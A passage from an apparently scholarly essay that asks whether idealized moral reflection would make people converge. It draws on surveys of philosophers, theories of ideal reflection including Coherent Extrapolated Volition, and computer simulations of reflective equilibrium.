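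This effect was unusual. Bourget and Chalmers tested nine other pairs of related questions and found no reliable order effects. One pair was Footbridge and normative ethics, so reading about the man on the bridge did not noticeably change which moral theory people chose. They then checked every pair in the survey, making 9,900 comparisons. Only two passed a threshold that one would be expected to pass by chance. One was the trolley pair. The other linked cognitivism to an apparently unrelated question about where concepts come from, and may well be due to chance.

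#### Whether bias explains the disagreement

Bias can make people disagree. In the disease case, two philosophers would agree 56% or 67% of the time if they read the same wording, depending on which one, but only 40% of the time if they read different wordings.

But philosophers who see the same cases in the same order still disagree. Whichever order Bourget and Chalmers used, between a quarter and a third of those who chose an answer to Footbridge would push the man. A bias that affects everyone similarly can explain why the group leans one way, but not why its members differ. Philosophers have also had years to read the famous cases in many orders and wordings, so a single presentation probably has little effect on their choice of theory. Their first encounter with the cases as students might have a more lasting effect, but these experiments did not test that.

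Biases that persist in philosophers with doctorates after 15 seconds of thought need not persist under idealized reflection, which excludes them by definition. The experiments suggest that philosophers are further from idealized reflection than one might have hoped, so their disagreement is weaker evidence of what it would produce.

### Temperament and background

Leiter thinks philosophers defend whatever moral views meet their psychological needs. If he is right, one might expect personality to predict which views they hold. In *The psychology of philosophy* (2021), Yaden and Anderson tested this by asking 314 philosophers the questions from the first PhilPapers survey and measuring their personality, well-being and life experiences. They found little or no evidence that personality or demographic traits predict philosophical views.

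A few other traits did predict philosophers' moral views. Philosophers who were more interested in numbers were more likely to be consequentialists, and those who had used psychedelics or marijuana were more likely to hold anti-realist or subjectivist views of morality. Neither correlation establishes causation. With 314 people and dozens of possible links to test, the study could also easily have missed correlations below about 0.2. So personality may have a small influence that the study could not detect, but a large one is unlikely unless it works through traits that questionnaires measure badly. Leiter could argue that deep psychological needs are such traits.

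Bourget and Chalmers had a much larger sample, and they also found that background predicts little about moral views.

| Trait or view | Moral view | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| American nationality | Consequentialism | −0.13 |
| American nationality | Moral realism | 0.13 |
| European nationality | Capital punishment is permissible | −0.19 |
| Being a woman | Capital punishment is permissible | −0.15 |
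| Later year of birth | Veganism | 0.27 |
| Humean view of practical reason | Consequentialism | 0.49 |
| Kantian view of practical reason | Deontology | 0.50 |
| Aristotelian view of practical reason | Virtue ethics | 0.50 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one variable that the other accounts for. Being American accounts for less than 2% of the variation in support for consequentialism, while holding a Humean view of practical reason accounts for about 24%. A philosopher's moral theory correlates far more strongly with their other philosophical views than with where they come from. We would expect this if philosophers try to make their views consistent, and it suggests that people who disagree about moral theory often disagree about deeper questions too.

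But philosophers don't divide neatly into a few camps. Belief in God, one of the two best single predictors in the survey, explains only 3.5% of the variation in the other answers. Ten well-chosen answers together explain about 12%.

Training and culture may still matter despite these weak correlations. Most of the respondents were analytic philosophers, so the survey had little variation in training to measure. Culture might do more to explain what these philosophers agree on. Smyth points out that moral realists claim to have escaped the influence of their society, yet have arrived at the broadly egalitarian convictions one would expect of people in their time and place.

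Younger philosophers support veganism more than older ones do, which also suggests that social setting matters. If more time spent reflecting led people to support veganism, support should rise with age, since older philosophers have had more years to reflect. But younger philosophers grew up when arguments against eating animals were easier to find, so they may have reflected on better material.

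### Choosing a specialty

The largest gap between specialists and other philosophers in the PhilPapers survey is over God. Of the philosophers of religion who took a side, 78% were theists, compared with 17% of everyone else. The specialists may have found good arguments that their colleagues don't know. Or people who already believe in God may be much more likely to specialize in philosophy of religion, which seems the likelier explanation for most of such a large gap. Bourget and Chalmers say they can't tell from their data whether the belief or the specialization came first.

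The same uncertainty affects a more encouraging result about ethics. The table shows how many specialists and non-specialists chose the more popular answer to seven questions, leaving out "other" answers.

| More popular answer | Specialists in | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley | Normative ethics | 87.8% | 82.1% |
| Don't push the man in Footbridge | Normative ethics | 75.8% | 70.6% |
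| Morality rests on principles | Normative ethics | 75.9% | 58.6% |
| Moral judgements are beliefs | Metaethics | 83.0% | 76.8% |
| "Ought" implies "can" | Metaethics | 76.8% | 67.8% |
| Human genetic engineering is permissible | Applied ethics | 82.8% | 75.8% |
| Stay out of the experience machine | Value theory | 87.1% | 83.6% |

On all these questions the specialists are more united. If studying the subject made them so, then reflection brings people together at least a little. But someone who thinks morality has no principles might find normative ethics dull and choose another subject, which would also make the specialists more united without anyone changing their mind. Bourget and Chalmers also list only statistically reliable differences, so the table leaves out questions on which specialists are about as divided as everyone else.

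Specialists don't always favour the answer that is most popular among other philosophers. Among applied ethicists who took a side, 40.6% thought it permissible to eat meat, compared with 55.1% of other philosophers. To find out how much of this difference comes from studying applied ethics and how much from who chooses to study it, researchers could question students before they choose a specialty and again years later.

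### Whether philosophers are the right people to test

We can draw conclusions about reflection from philosophers only if they reflect better than other people, and most of them think they do. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries. The vast majority believed that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training helps people acquire it. They widely agreed that philosophers are better than others at analysing moral problems. They were more divided on whether philosophers are also better at judging them, though most thought so.

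Experts in many fields think highly of their own expertise, so this survey can't establish whether philosophers have it. Other evidence supports philosophers' confidence in their analytical skill. It includes the reflection tests and the psychologist Deanna Kuhn's 1991 finding that philosophy graduate students were much better at evaluating arguments and evidence than other groups, including schoolteachers.

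Schwitzgebel and Cushman describe two further experiments in which philosophers' judgements were about as easily swayed as other people's, although they moved in the opposite direction. In one, people judged an act differently depending on whether the description had them or someone else performing it. In the other, their moral judgements shifted when there was a smell of cleaning product. Experts in other fields are also susceptible to such effects. One study found that intelligence analysts were more likely than college students to choose differently depending on whether the options were worded with "saved" or "die".

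Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by their results, and they still suspect that the effects would disappear at some level of expertise. They doubt, for example, that the order of the cases would have changed the verdicts of Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known papers on the trolley problem. Their sample of ethics specialists may have included few people who had thought about the problem as much as she had.

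Philosophers are therefore a good group for testing whether skilled analysis leads people to the same moral theory, and so far it hasn't. We can learn less from them about what unbiased people would conclude, because nobody has shown that philosophers are less biased than anyone else.

### What better reflection would change

Better reflection would probably remove some of the disagreement. For example, agreement about God might reduce disagreement about abortion, and philosophers who answer differently only because they read different wordings might come to agree. But these causes mostly affect practical questions and verdicts on particular cases.

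Disagreement about moral theory looks more durable. Philosophers disagree about cases even when all the facts are stipulated and everyone reads the cases in the same order. No known error or bias clearly separates the supporters of one theory from those of another. The most likely remaining explanation is that they give different weight to things such as people's welfare and not using anyone as a means. This supports the claim that better reflection would leave most of this disagreement unresolved.

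Still, an explanation reached by elimination can be wrong if the list of alternatives is incomplete. Condorcet did not notice the bias that made him so patient about ending slavery, and philosophers today may make mistakes that nobody has thought to test for.

The effects of training, generation and choice of specialty could support either side, since the existing data can't distinguish people who learned something from people who were already different. Better data might not settle how to interpret the effects of temperament. Suppose researchers found that unusually compassionate people tend to become utilitarians. One philosopher might call their compassion a bias that ideal reflection should correct for, and another might call it part of what makes their values their own. Correcting for it might bring people's values closer together, but they might no longer recognise those values as theirs.

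## What idealized reflection is and whether it has one endpoint

Whether reflection should correct for a person's compassion depends on what ideal reflection involves. Philosophers have described it in several ways, usually to explain what "right" or "good" means. Some thought that everyone who reflected ideally would agree, but others did not.

### Ideal observers and informed desires

In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed, roughly, that an act is right if every ideal observer would approve of it. An ideal observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. Firth's theory depends on ideal observers agreeing, because if one would approve of an act and another would condemn it, the act is neither right nor wrong. But two observers could know all the non-moral facts and be impartial, and still disagree about how much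 priority to give the worst off.

People can also disagree about who counts as ideal. Firth's observer is dispassionate, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers think emotions can help people gain moral knowledge. On their view, an observer without passions might lack some of that knowledge.

Richard Brandt doubted that ideal observers would agree, and his evidence included his own study of the Hopi people of Arizona. According to the encyclopedia, he found differences in basic moral attitudes between the Hopi and white Americans that he couldn't explain by differences in non-moral beliefs. For example, Hopi children played with captured birds so roughly that the birds often died. Adults saw little wrong with this, though Brandt found no sign that they thought birds felt less pain. Michele Moody-Adams has questioned whether an outsider can ever be sure that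 no relevant difference in belief remains.

Brandt's own account, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), deals with each person separately. A desire is rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which someone goes over the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly, without pressure from anyone else. A woman who has avoided dogs since one bit her in childhood might lose her aversion this way. But two people who care about strangers to very different degrees could both complete the process and still differ, because nothing in it gives people a desire in common.

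### Problems with full information

David Velleman objected in 1988 that the same facts can affect people differently depending on how they are presented. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's disease case, a change of wording changed many philosophers' choices, which shows how large the effect can be. Brandt asked for the most vivid presentation, but there may not be one. For example, a photograph of a famine makes one child's hunger vivid, while a chart makes the number of hungry children vivid.

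David Sobel pointed out in 1994 that some experiences don't fit into one life. To compare two lives properly, a person would have to know what each is like from the inside. Part of what a sheltered Amish life is like, in his example, is not knowing what else the world offers, and someone who has already lived in a big city can't experience that ignorance. Wiping her memory before each life and restoring all her memories at the end might get around this, but Sobel doubted that someone who suddenly remembered a huge number of lives would be able to judge them well.

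Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a person needs a certain character to appreciate some lives. A cautious person and a reckless one will get different things from the same mountain climb. Someone able to appreciate every life would need traits that no single person could combine. Even if such a person could exist and advise me, she would be so unlike me that I might wonder why her preferences should determine what is good for me.

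These objections matter less when a person is only mistaken about means. Someone who wants gin and is about to drink petrol will put the glass down no matter how we tell her what is in it. The objections matter more when she is deciding what to want for its own sake. Then there may be more than one answer to what she would want if she knew everything, even though we are asking about only one person.

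### Whether rational people would want the same things

Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), gives one of the best-known arguments that ideal reflection has a single endpoint. In outline, it goes like this:

1. To say that there is a reason to do something is to say that we would want it done if we were fully rational.
2. When people argue about reasons they are talking about the same thing, so a reason for one person is a reason for anyone in the same circumstances.
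3. So a claim about reasons is true only if all fully rational people would want the same thing done in those circumstances.
4. Fully rational people have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones, and have made their desires as coherent and unified as possible.
5. Becoming fully rational in this way would lead everyone to the same desires.
6. So some claims about reasons, including moral reasons, are true.

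The opening steps of Smith's argument are about what people mean, and they could be correct even if rational people's desires did not converge. Every claim about reasons would then be false, much as error theorists say of moral claims. Smith accepts this, and thinks we can find out whether people would converge only by reflecting and arguing with one another. So the argument depends on the claim that full rationality leads everyone to the same desires.

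Smith thinks that becoming coherent involves both removing conflicts between desires and finding general desires that explain and justify particular ones, much as Rawls looked for principles to fit considered judgements. Somebody who wants to help her sister, her neighbour and a stranger on the bus may come to want to help people in general, including people she had never thought about. Reflection can therefore create new desires, and people who start out caring about different individuals might end up caring about everyone. Smith also points to moral disputes that argument has helped resolve, and blames many of the rest on distorting factors like those that cause disputes in science.

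But people who generalise from different desires can also end up disagreeing more. Suppose Ben cares a lot about people in need and somewhat about letting people keep what they earn, while Clara cares somewhat about the first and a lot about the second. At first they both support moderate taxes. Ben then makes his desires coherent by deciding that earnings matter only because respecting them tends to help people in need. Clara makes hers coherent by deciding that helping is admirable but that nobody may force anyone to do it. Both now have more unified desires, and neither has made an obvious mistake, but they disagree about taxes.

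Smith needs a further premise to show that people with coherent desires would have the same desires. He could argue that either Ben or Clara must have overlooked something, or that rationality requires some particular desires. In later work he argued for the second, claiming that an ideal agent must want to help people use their rational capacities and not to interfere when they do. If this were true, it would produce some convergence. But it is hard to see why someone who cared only about her own rational capacities would have to be worse at reasoning.

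Smith also considers a successful criminal who thinks he has a reason to enrich himself however much it harms others. Smith replies that the criminal must believe that every fully rational person would agree, and that it is arrogant of him to keep believing this when almost nobody agrees with him. The criticism is fair if the criminal makes claims about what everyone has reason to do. But he could stop making such claims and just go on wanting money, leaving Smith no belief to criticise.

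### The ideally coherent Caligula

Sharon Street, a philosopher at New York University, denies that rationality leads everyone to the same desires. A blog post about her work, *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), summarises her constructivist view that something is a reason for a person if their judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of their other judgements about reasons. On this view, someone who started with very different judgements could reflect perfectly and end up with very different reasons.

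The hard case for this view is the ideally coherent Caligula, whom Street takes from Allan Gibbard. He values torturing people, knows all the facts, and has no other values or beliefs that conflict with valuing torture. Reflection therefore gives him no reason to stop. *Objectivity and Truth* compares three responses. Realists think Caligula could exist but would be wrong to act on his values. Kantians think no such person could exist. Humeans, including Street, think he could exist and would have a reason to torture people.

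The Kantian response would most help someone who expects convergence. Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who acts for reasons must value their own capacity to choose, and must therefore value the same capacity in others. Caligula could grant that he values his capacity to choose but say that he values it because it is his. Sidgwick's egoist argues similarly, and Sidgwick never found an inconsistency in that argument.

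Street tries to make the Humean response easier to accept. She says that hardly any real person could be as coherent as Caligula, and that his reasons might seem less strange if we could imagine him in full detail. She adds that his having a reason to torture doesn't give us one, so we can still condemn him. She also thinks we would be entitled to stop him. These replies may make her view less repugnant, but they don't suggest that Caligula would change his mind, so he remains a counterexample to the idea that all rational beings would converge.

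Some imaginary eccentrics turn out to be less coherent than they first appear. Parfit described a man who cares about pain as most people do, except that he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports Street's observation that if the man starts to care about his pain when Tuesday arrives, his earlier and later selves are effectively in conflict. The earlier self may have to plot to stop the later one from cancelling the agony. Caligula doesn't face this conflict, because he wants the same thing every day.

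Street's most relevant reply for questions about humans is that real people are not like Caligula. Cruel people usually love someone, resent cruelty to themselves, or believe something false about their victims, and reflection can work on any of these. Street allows that humans may have similar reasons, but only because they share a nature and live in similar circumstances. On her view, whether humans would converge depends on how alike they are to begin with. Even decent people, such as Ben and Clara, could fail to converge.

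Reflection could also leave a single person undecided. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* argues that Street's view implausibly implies that some agents whose own judgements conflict have no reason to choose any of the available options. She could reply that further reflection would resolve the conflict, but there may be more than one way to resolve it.

### Choosing a procedure

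Anyone who says that people should follow their reflective endpoints has to say which procedure leads to them. Carlsmith's *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021) considers three ways to choose that procedure.

We could look for a procedure that is best whatever the person thinks of it. Giving people full information is the most plausible candidate, but facts alone don't settle which of two conflicting values a person should give up. Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate machines whose purpose the real Carlsmith can't understand. The real Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies. His enlarged self might have discovered something precious or gone badly astray, and it isn't clear what would make either description correct.

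We could instead use the procedure that the person favours now. But people may be undecided about how to reflect, and if their current preference determines which procedure is right, they can never be mistaken about which one to use. Some people would choose a procedure that protected their present beliefs from unwelcome evidence.

Or we could use the procedure that the person would favour after reflecting. This is circular, like telling a committee to choose a voting system by using the best voting system. People who have gone through a procedure can also easily come to approve of it. Suppose a novel contains nothing false but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hasn't read it may regard it as brainwashing, but after reading it she would be glad that it had corrected her views.

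#### How the order of arguments can matter

Even a small difference between procedures can lead the same person to different endpoints. Suppose Anna trusts any moral verdict that still feels certain after calm thought, and also believes that welfare is the only thing that matters in itself. She then considers Transplant for the first time, and feels certain that the surgeon must not kill one patient to save five, even if nobody else would ever be affected.

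She could then hear either of two valid arguments.

- **From the case:** Verdicts that feel certain are trustworthy. It feels certain that the surgeon must not kill. So something besides welfare matters.
- **From the principle:** Only welfare matters. So the surgeon should kill. But it feels certain that he must not. So verdicts that feel certain are not always trustworthy.

Suppose both procedures take one argument at a time, and Anna accepts an argument whenever she currently believes its premises. One procedure begins with cases and the other with principles.

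| Procedure | What Anna gives up | What she keeps | Why the other argument now fails to move her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases first | Only welfare matters | Trust in verdicts that feel certain | She no longer believes that only welfare matters |
| Principles first | Trust in verdicts that feel certain | Only welfare matters | She no longer trusts the verdict about the surgeon |

Each result is consistent, and going through the arguments again will not change either one. The difference can also affect her views on other questions, such as population ethics. The cases-first Anna could reject the Repugnant Conclusion because she feels certain it is false, while the principles-first Anna would distrust that feeling and might accept the conclusion. The two Annas would then want very different futures, although they began as the same person and learned the same facts.

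One might object that an ideal reasoner would consider both arguments together and give up whichever of the two beliefs she held less firmly. If Anna was much surer of one belief from the start, this would work, and the order of the arguments would not matter. But if she was about equally sure of both, she would need a rule for how much to trust intuitions compared with simple principles, and she could reasonably adopt more than one. It is hard to judge from a single example how often reflection could reasonably go more than one way, which is one reason researchers have turned to simulations.

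Carlsmith allows that different procedures might converge, or at least lead to many of the same conclusions. For instance, he doubts that many of his idealized selves would devote themselves to eating as many bricks as possible. They could therefore agree that some lives would be a waste but still disagree about which life would be best.

### Acting only where people's wishes agree

One proposal uses this sort of partial agreement. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) asked what an extremely powerful AI should do for humanity. If someone wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B, giving them box B would serve them better. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to apply this idea to everybody and act on what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together".

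He did not assume there would be one answer, even for one person. He used "spread" for cases where a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable, "muddle" for cases where they contradict one another, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain them to the person today. He noted that versions of the same person whose lives had gone differently by chance would probably design different AIs.

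Yudkowsky handles disagreement by having the AI act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere. The strength and clarity of a wish count as well as the number of people who share it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something should take less agreement than bringing about something specific. If our distant future selves would probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, that could in his view justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not encouraging everyone to fill their lives with them. Where humanity has not yet made up its mind, the AI should leave the options open. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate at all, it should stop and fail visibly and safely. In a remark quoted on LessWrong's page on *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he says "coherent"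 means that the AI should act on the coherent parts of a person's extrapolated wishes, not that all of those wishes must cohere.

This is a sensible precaution, and it means the proposal doesn't need full reflective convergence. But someone still has to choose how much agreement is enough and how to measure the strength of a wish. Yudkowsky would allow changes to the procedure itself based on the extrapolated wishes, which raises Carlsmith's worry again that many different procedures could each end up supported by the wishes they produce.

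The condition that people grow up together makes the forecast more realistic, since people do influence one another, and it lets them learn from each other. But that influence might also produce some of the coherence that the AI found without anyone having learned anything. In Sherif's dark room, the subjects' estimates moved closer together as they listened to one another, although they were not discovering anything about the spot of light.

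### Choices that reflection leaves open

Yudkowsky requires the most agreement for steering humanity towards a narrow range of futures. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in the Forethought essay that people are least likely to agree on such a range, at least if moral anti-realism is true. They think there are too many free parameters, and people reflecting in different ways have no reason to set all of them alike.

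They start from the favourable case of two classical utilitarians who disagree about which experiences are best. The utilitarians would also have to agree on what pleasure is and which brains or other physical structures produce it most efficiently. Some of these questions are factual. But if no objective feature of an experience shows how valuable it is, the two utilitarians could know everything about the options and still rank them differently. A person might not even be able to have some of these experiences without becoming someone else.

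People who are not classical utilitarians have even more to settle. They need a theory of welfare, a view about whether anything besides welfare matters, and rates of exchange between different goods. If extra amounts of a good become less valuable as the total grows, they also need to say how quickly.

The procedure of reflection also leaves choices open. People have to decide how much to care about consistency, which arguments to find persuasive, how far they are willing to move from their current values, and how much weight to give intuitions compared with virtues such as simplicity. Someone who gives a lot of weight to simplicity may accept the Repugnant Conclusion to keep their theory simple, while someone who gives more weight to intuition will look for a more complicated theory that avoids it.

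The more choices two people face, the less likely they are to agree on all of them. If they face 20 independent choices and have a 90% chance of agreeing on each, the chance that they agree on all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. This rough calculation is too pessimistic in some ways, because people who agree on one choice will often agree on related ones, and a small difference on some choices may not matter.

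The best reply is that human psychology narrows these choices a great deal. Nearly everyone dislikes pain, loves particular people, and enjoys things like music and company. Shared psychology can produce agreement even about things nobody has tried. For example, any two people would reject almost every possible mixture of chemicals as a meal, including mixtures no one has ever tasted, because almost all of them would be disgusting or deadly. If shared psychology raised the chance of agreement on each of the 20 choices from 90% to 99%, the chance of agreement on all of them would rise from 12% to about 82%.

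Forethought accepts that humans share some preferences but thinks these are far too weak to make people agree on which experiences are best. It compares such agreement to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack. This seems too pessimistic about the early stages of the search but about right for the last one, since two people who rule out all the same bad experiences can still disagree about which is best. Human tastes also evolved in response to a small range of experiences, so they may give little guidance about very unfamiliar ones. And if people use technology to alter their own minds, as Moorhouse and MacAskill expect some to do, they may no longer share the psychology that was supposed to make them agree.

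Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt the popular view that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs. They think it more likely that either almost nobody would converge or something about the world would lead many kinds of minds to the same values, as some moral realists expect. But if people could be content with a wide range of futures, human nature might bring them close enough together, even though each would have chosen a slightly different future.

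## Formal models of reflection from different starting points

Anna could end up with either of two opposite views, depending on which argument she heard first. One invented case can show this is possible, but not how often it would happen or what makes it more likely. To study those questions, researchers have turned reflective equilibrium into rules a computer can follow and run them from thousands of starting points.

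### A score for reflection

Most of this work uses a model from *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun 2021). A topic in the model is a fixed list of sentences and their negations, linked by valid arguments, so that some sentences imply others. A person's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts. They can conflict in ways she hasn't noticed, but she can't accept both a sentence and its negation. Her *theory* is a consistent set of sentences from the same list, which serve as her principles.

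The model gives each combination of commitments and theory a score:

Z = a × Account + s × Systematicity + f × Faithfulness

The weights a, s and f add up to 1, and each measure has a maximum of 1.

- Account = 1 − (m/n)², where n is the number of sentences on the list, not counting negations, and m measures the mismatch between theory and commitments. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds 1 to m. Each implication of the theory on which the person has no view adds 0.3.
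- Systematicity = 1 − ((p − 1)/q)², where p is the number of principles and q is the number of sentences that follow from them, including the principles themselves.
- Faithfulness = 1 − (g/n)², where g is the number of initial commitments that the person has dropped or reversed. New commitments cost nothing.

Reflection then goes as follows.

1. Keep the commitments fixed and choose the theory that gives the highest score.
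2. Keep the theory fixed and choose the commitments that give the highest score.
3. Repeat until neither step changes anything. If options tie, keep the current one if it is among them, and otherwise pick at random.

Beisbart and colleagues prove that the score never falls and that the process always stops. But the model compares each person with her own initial commitments, so two people can both improve their scores without getting closer to each other. Even for one person, the process may have more than one possible endpoint. In one of their examples, the initial commitments support two rival principles equally well, and the one the person ends up with is chosen at random.

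### Two people and a trolley

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with four sentences based on a 2008 paper by Thomson.

- *Judge*: a judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to save five hostages.
- *Divert*: a bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.
- *Push*: a bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save five.
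- *No Killing*: one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone.

No Killing implies Judge and Push, and contradicts Divert. Suppose Dana starts out accepting Judge, Divert and Push. Eric accepts Judge and Push but thinks the bystander must not divert the trolley. Neither has a view on No Killing.

Dana's best options are to adopt No Killing as her only principle or to treat her three verdicts as three separate principles. No Killing contradicts one of her commitments and implies one sentence she has no view on, namely itself, so the mismatch is 1.3 and its account is 1 − (1.3/4)², or 0.894. Her three verdicts fit her commitments better but are less systematic. The table compares the two theories under two of the sets of weights that Freivogel used. It leaves out faithfulness because the choice of theory doesn't affect it.

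| Dana's theory | Account | Systematicity | Systematic weights (0.55, 0.35, 0.10) | Faithful weights (0.46, 0.10, 0.44) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Killing | 0.894 | 1 | 0.842 | 0.511 |
| Three separate verdicts | 0.994 | 0.75 | 0.809 | 0.532 |

With the systematic weights, Dana adopts No Killing. She then revises her commitments and gives up Divert, because reversing one initial commitment costs her less than keeping a verdict that her theory contradicts. Eric adopts No Killing too, without having to give up anything. They now agree on all four sentences. (Thomson's own change of mind was much like Dana's. She had long thought that the bystander may divert the trolley, and in the 2008 paper she argued that he may not.)

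With the faithful weights, Dana keeps her three verdicts and rejects No Killing, while Eric still accepts it. They also end up disagreeing about the bystander. Neither has made a mistake by the model's standards, since each has the highest-scoring view available to them. Dana's final view scores 0.975, only slightly more than the 0.9725 Eric's view would have scored for her.

The weights are therefore a free parameter that can determine whether people converge. Beisbart and colleagues mention several possibilities: the weights might be fixed as part of the method, depend on the topic, or be left to each person. If each person chooses, two people who start with Dana's commitments can finish with different views.

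The agreement under the systematic weights is also fragile. Dana gave up Divert because nothing on the list explained all her verdicts. Suppose we add a fifth sentence, *Redirect*: one may redirect an existing threat towards fewer people, but may not create a new threat that kills someone. Redirect implies all three of Dana's verdicts, so she can adopt it as her only principle and keep everything she started with. She and Eric, who holds No Killing, then both get perfect scores, and neither would have a reason to prefer the other's view under any choice of weights. Philosophers are good at thinking up principles like Redirect, which may be one reason their debates last so long.

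### Thousands of random pairs

To see what usually happens, Freivogel randomly generated 13,000 artificial topics, each with seven sentences without content and between five and eight arguments. He gave each topic two random sets of initial commitments, as if two people were reflecting on it separately with the same arguments and weights. He counted only what he calls full equilibria, in which the score is as high as possible and the commitments exactly match the theory's implications.

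About half of the 26,000 simulated people reached a full equilibrium, and 77% of those could reach only one. In 2,444 pairs, both people could reach exactly one equilibrium, and in 648 of those pairs (27%) it was the same one.

Requiring identical views is a strict test, so Freivogel also used two looser measures. Two sets of commitments are *compatible* if a person could hold both without contradiction. Their *similarity* runs from 0, when they contradict each other on every sentence, to 1, when they are identical. If one person has a view on a sentence and the other has none, that counts as half a contradiction.

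The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% before reflection to 31% after it. Part of this rise came from removing contradictions within positions rather than from positions moving closer together. Many of the random starting positions contradicted themselves, which made them incompatible with anything, and resolving those contradictions would alone make some pairs compatible. Average similarity rose more modestly, from 0.46 to 0.57. Reflection also made 17% of the initially compatible pairs incompatible.

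Freivogel repeated the simulations with other weights.

| Weights (account, systematicity, faithfulness) | Pairs with the same endpoint | Compatible, before and after | Similarity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18%, 57% | 0.59, 0.67 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 31% | 5%, 31% | 0.53, 0.59 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7%, 31% | 0.46, 0.57 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 24% | 13%, 30% | 0.56, 0.57 |
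| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13%, 23% | 0.54, 0.55 |

(The "before" figures differ because different pairs reach full equilibria under different weights.) Simulated people agree most when systematicity is weighted heavily, and hardly move closer when faithfulness is. Freivogel's explanation is that a demand for simple, far-reaching theories leaves few to choose from. None of these simulations paired people with different weights, which would presumably make agreement rarer.

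He then took 30 topics of seven sentences each and started from all 2,186 possible sets of initial commitments. In a typical topic, 870 of these sets led to a full equilibrium, but there were only 22 different equilibria among them. That is a good answer to critics who say that reflective equilibrium just tidies up whatever people already believed. But in all 30 topics, every sentence was accepted at some endpoint and rejected at another, so reflection ruled out most combinations of views but no individual view. Freivogel replies that people who find themselves so far apart should suspect that their reflection isn't finished. They probably should, but the model doesn't cover what they would do next.

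### Taking cases one at a time

The people in this model survey every sentence at once, whereas real people meet cases one by one. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) presents a model in which people do the latter. A case is a string of five yes-or-no features. A person's principle consists of a central example and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When an intuition about a case conflicts with the principle, the person can change the example, change the limit, ignore the intuition or come back to the case later.

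Ten simulated people who began with different principles usually ended with nearly ten different principles. Those who began with the same principle diverged less, but they still often diverged, and more so when they had more intuitions, because each conflict was another chance to resolve it differently. They mostly ended in agreement only if they also met the cases in the same order, ranked the features in the same way and had the same habits for resolving conflicts.

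Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that real people would do no better than their simulated ones, because the model's simplifications make reflection easier. That seems wrong in one respect, because the simulated people never reconsider a case once they have classified it. This helps each of them settle on a principle, but it also locks in early accidents that a real person could later undo. The model therefore probably exaggerates how far careful people would drift apart.

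### Letting people learn from one another

Neither model lets people talk to each other. In a later paper, *Precedent and rest stop convergence in reflective equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter let each person see how others had classified a case. In their introduction to a collection on reflective equilibrium, Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) report that the more connections people had, the more likely they were to settle on the same principle. But as in Sherif's dark room, people who influence one another can converge without having found anything out.

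In *Seeking a reflective equilibrium in the face of disagreement*, Tersman (2024) considers how people should respond when they learn that others disagree. As Brun and colleagues describe his view, someone who finds that an equally competent person rejects one of her judgements should stop using it as a starting point. Dana and Eric would then both set aside their verdicts on diverting the trolley and begin with only Judge and Push. With the original four sentences, both would adopt No Killing, even under the faithful weights. But if Redirect is on the list, it ties with No Killing, and each has to pick at random. Tersman accepts the general drawback that the fewer judgements people start from, the more theories will fit them.

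The philosopher Richard Lohse has used a variant of the model to study Rawls's idea that citizens with different moral doctrines might still agree on a conception of political justice. In Lohse's simulations, agreement became more likely as more of the doctrines implied the conception, as Rawls largely suspected. Lohse offers the result as a benchmark because his assumptions are so simplified.

### What small models can show about people

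A single example in a model can refute a sweeping claim. These models show that two people can follow a sensible procedure perfectly and still disagree, and that reflection can bring people closer without making them agree. They also help identify what affects whether people agree, such as how much they value simple theories and which rival principles they have thought of.

These models don't show what share of people would converge. The 27% figure describes random commitments about meaningless sentences, and human commitments are far from random. Nearly everyone starts out thinking that agony is bad, for instance, and Freivogel found that similar starting views tended to lead to similar final ones. But real topics are much bigger than the modeled ones. Freivogel mentions one careful application of reflective equilibrium that involved over a hundred elements, and he expects more sentences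 to produce more ties and more possible endpoints, which would make convergence less likely. Nobody knows whether this effect is stronger than the effect of similar starting views.

The results also depend on how researchers build the model. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, a later study of four variants, found that their behaviour depended too much on the set-up to support any general conclusion about how well they perform. Freivogel's measure of similarity also counts all sentences equally, although a disagreement about what to fill the universe with could matter more than all the others.

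### When shared evidence brings people together

Bayesians, who treat belief as a matter of degree and revise it by the rules of probability, have a much more optimistic result. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two people who rule out the same possibilities will come to agree if they keep receiving the same evidence, however far apart they began.

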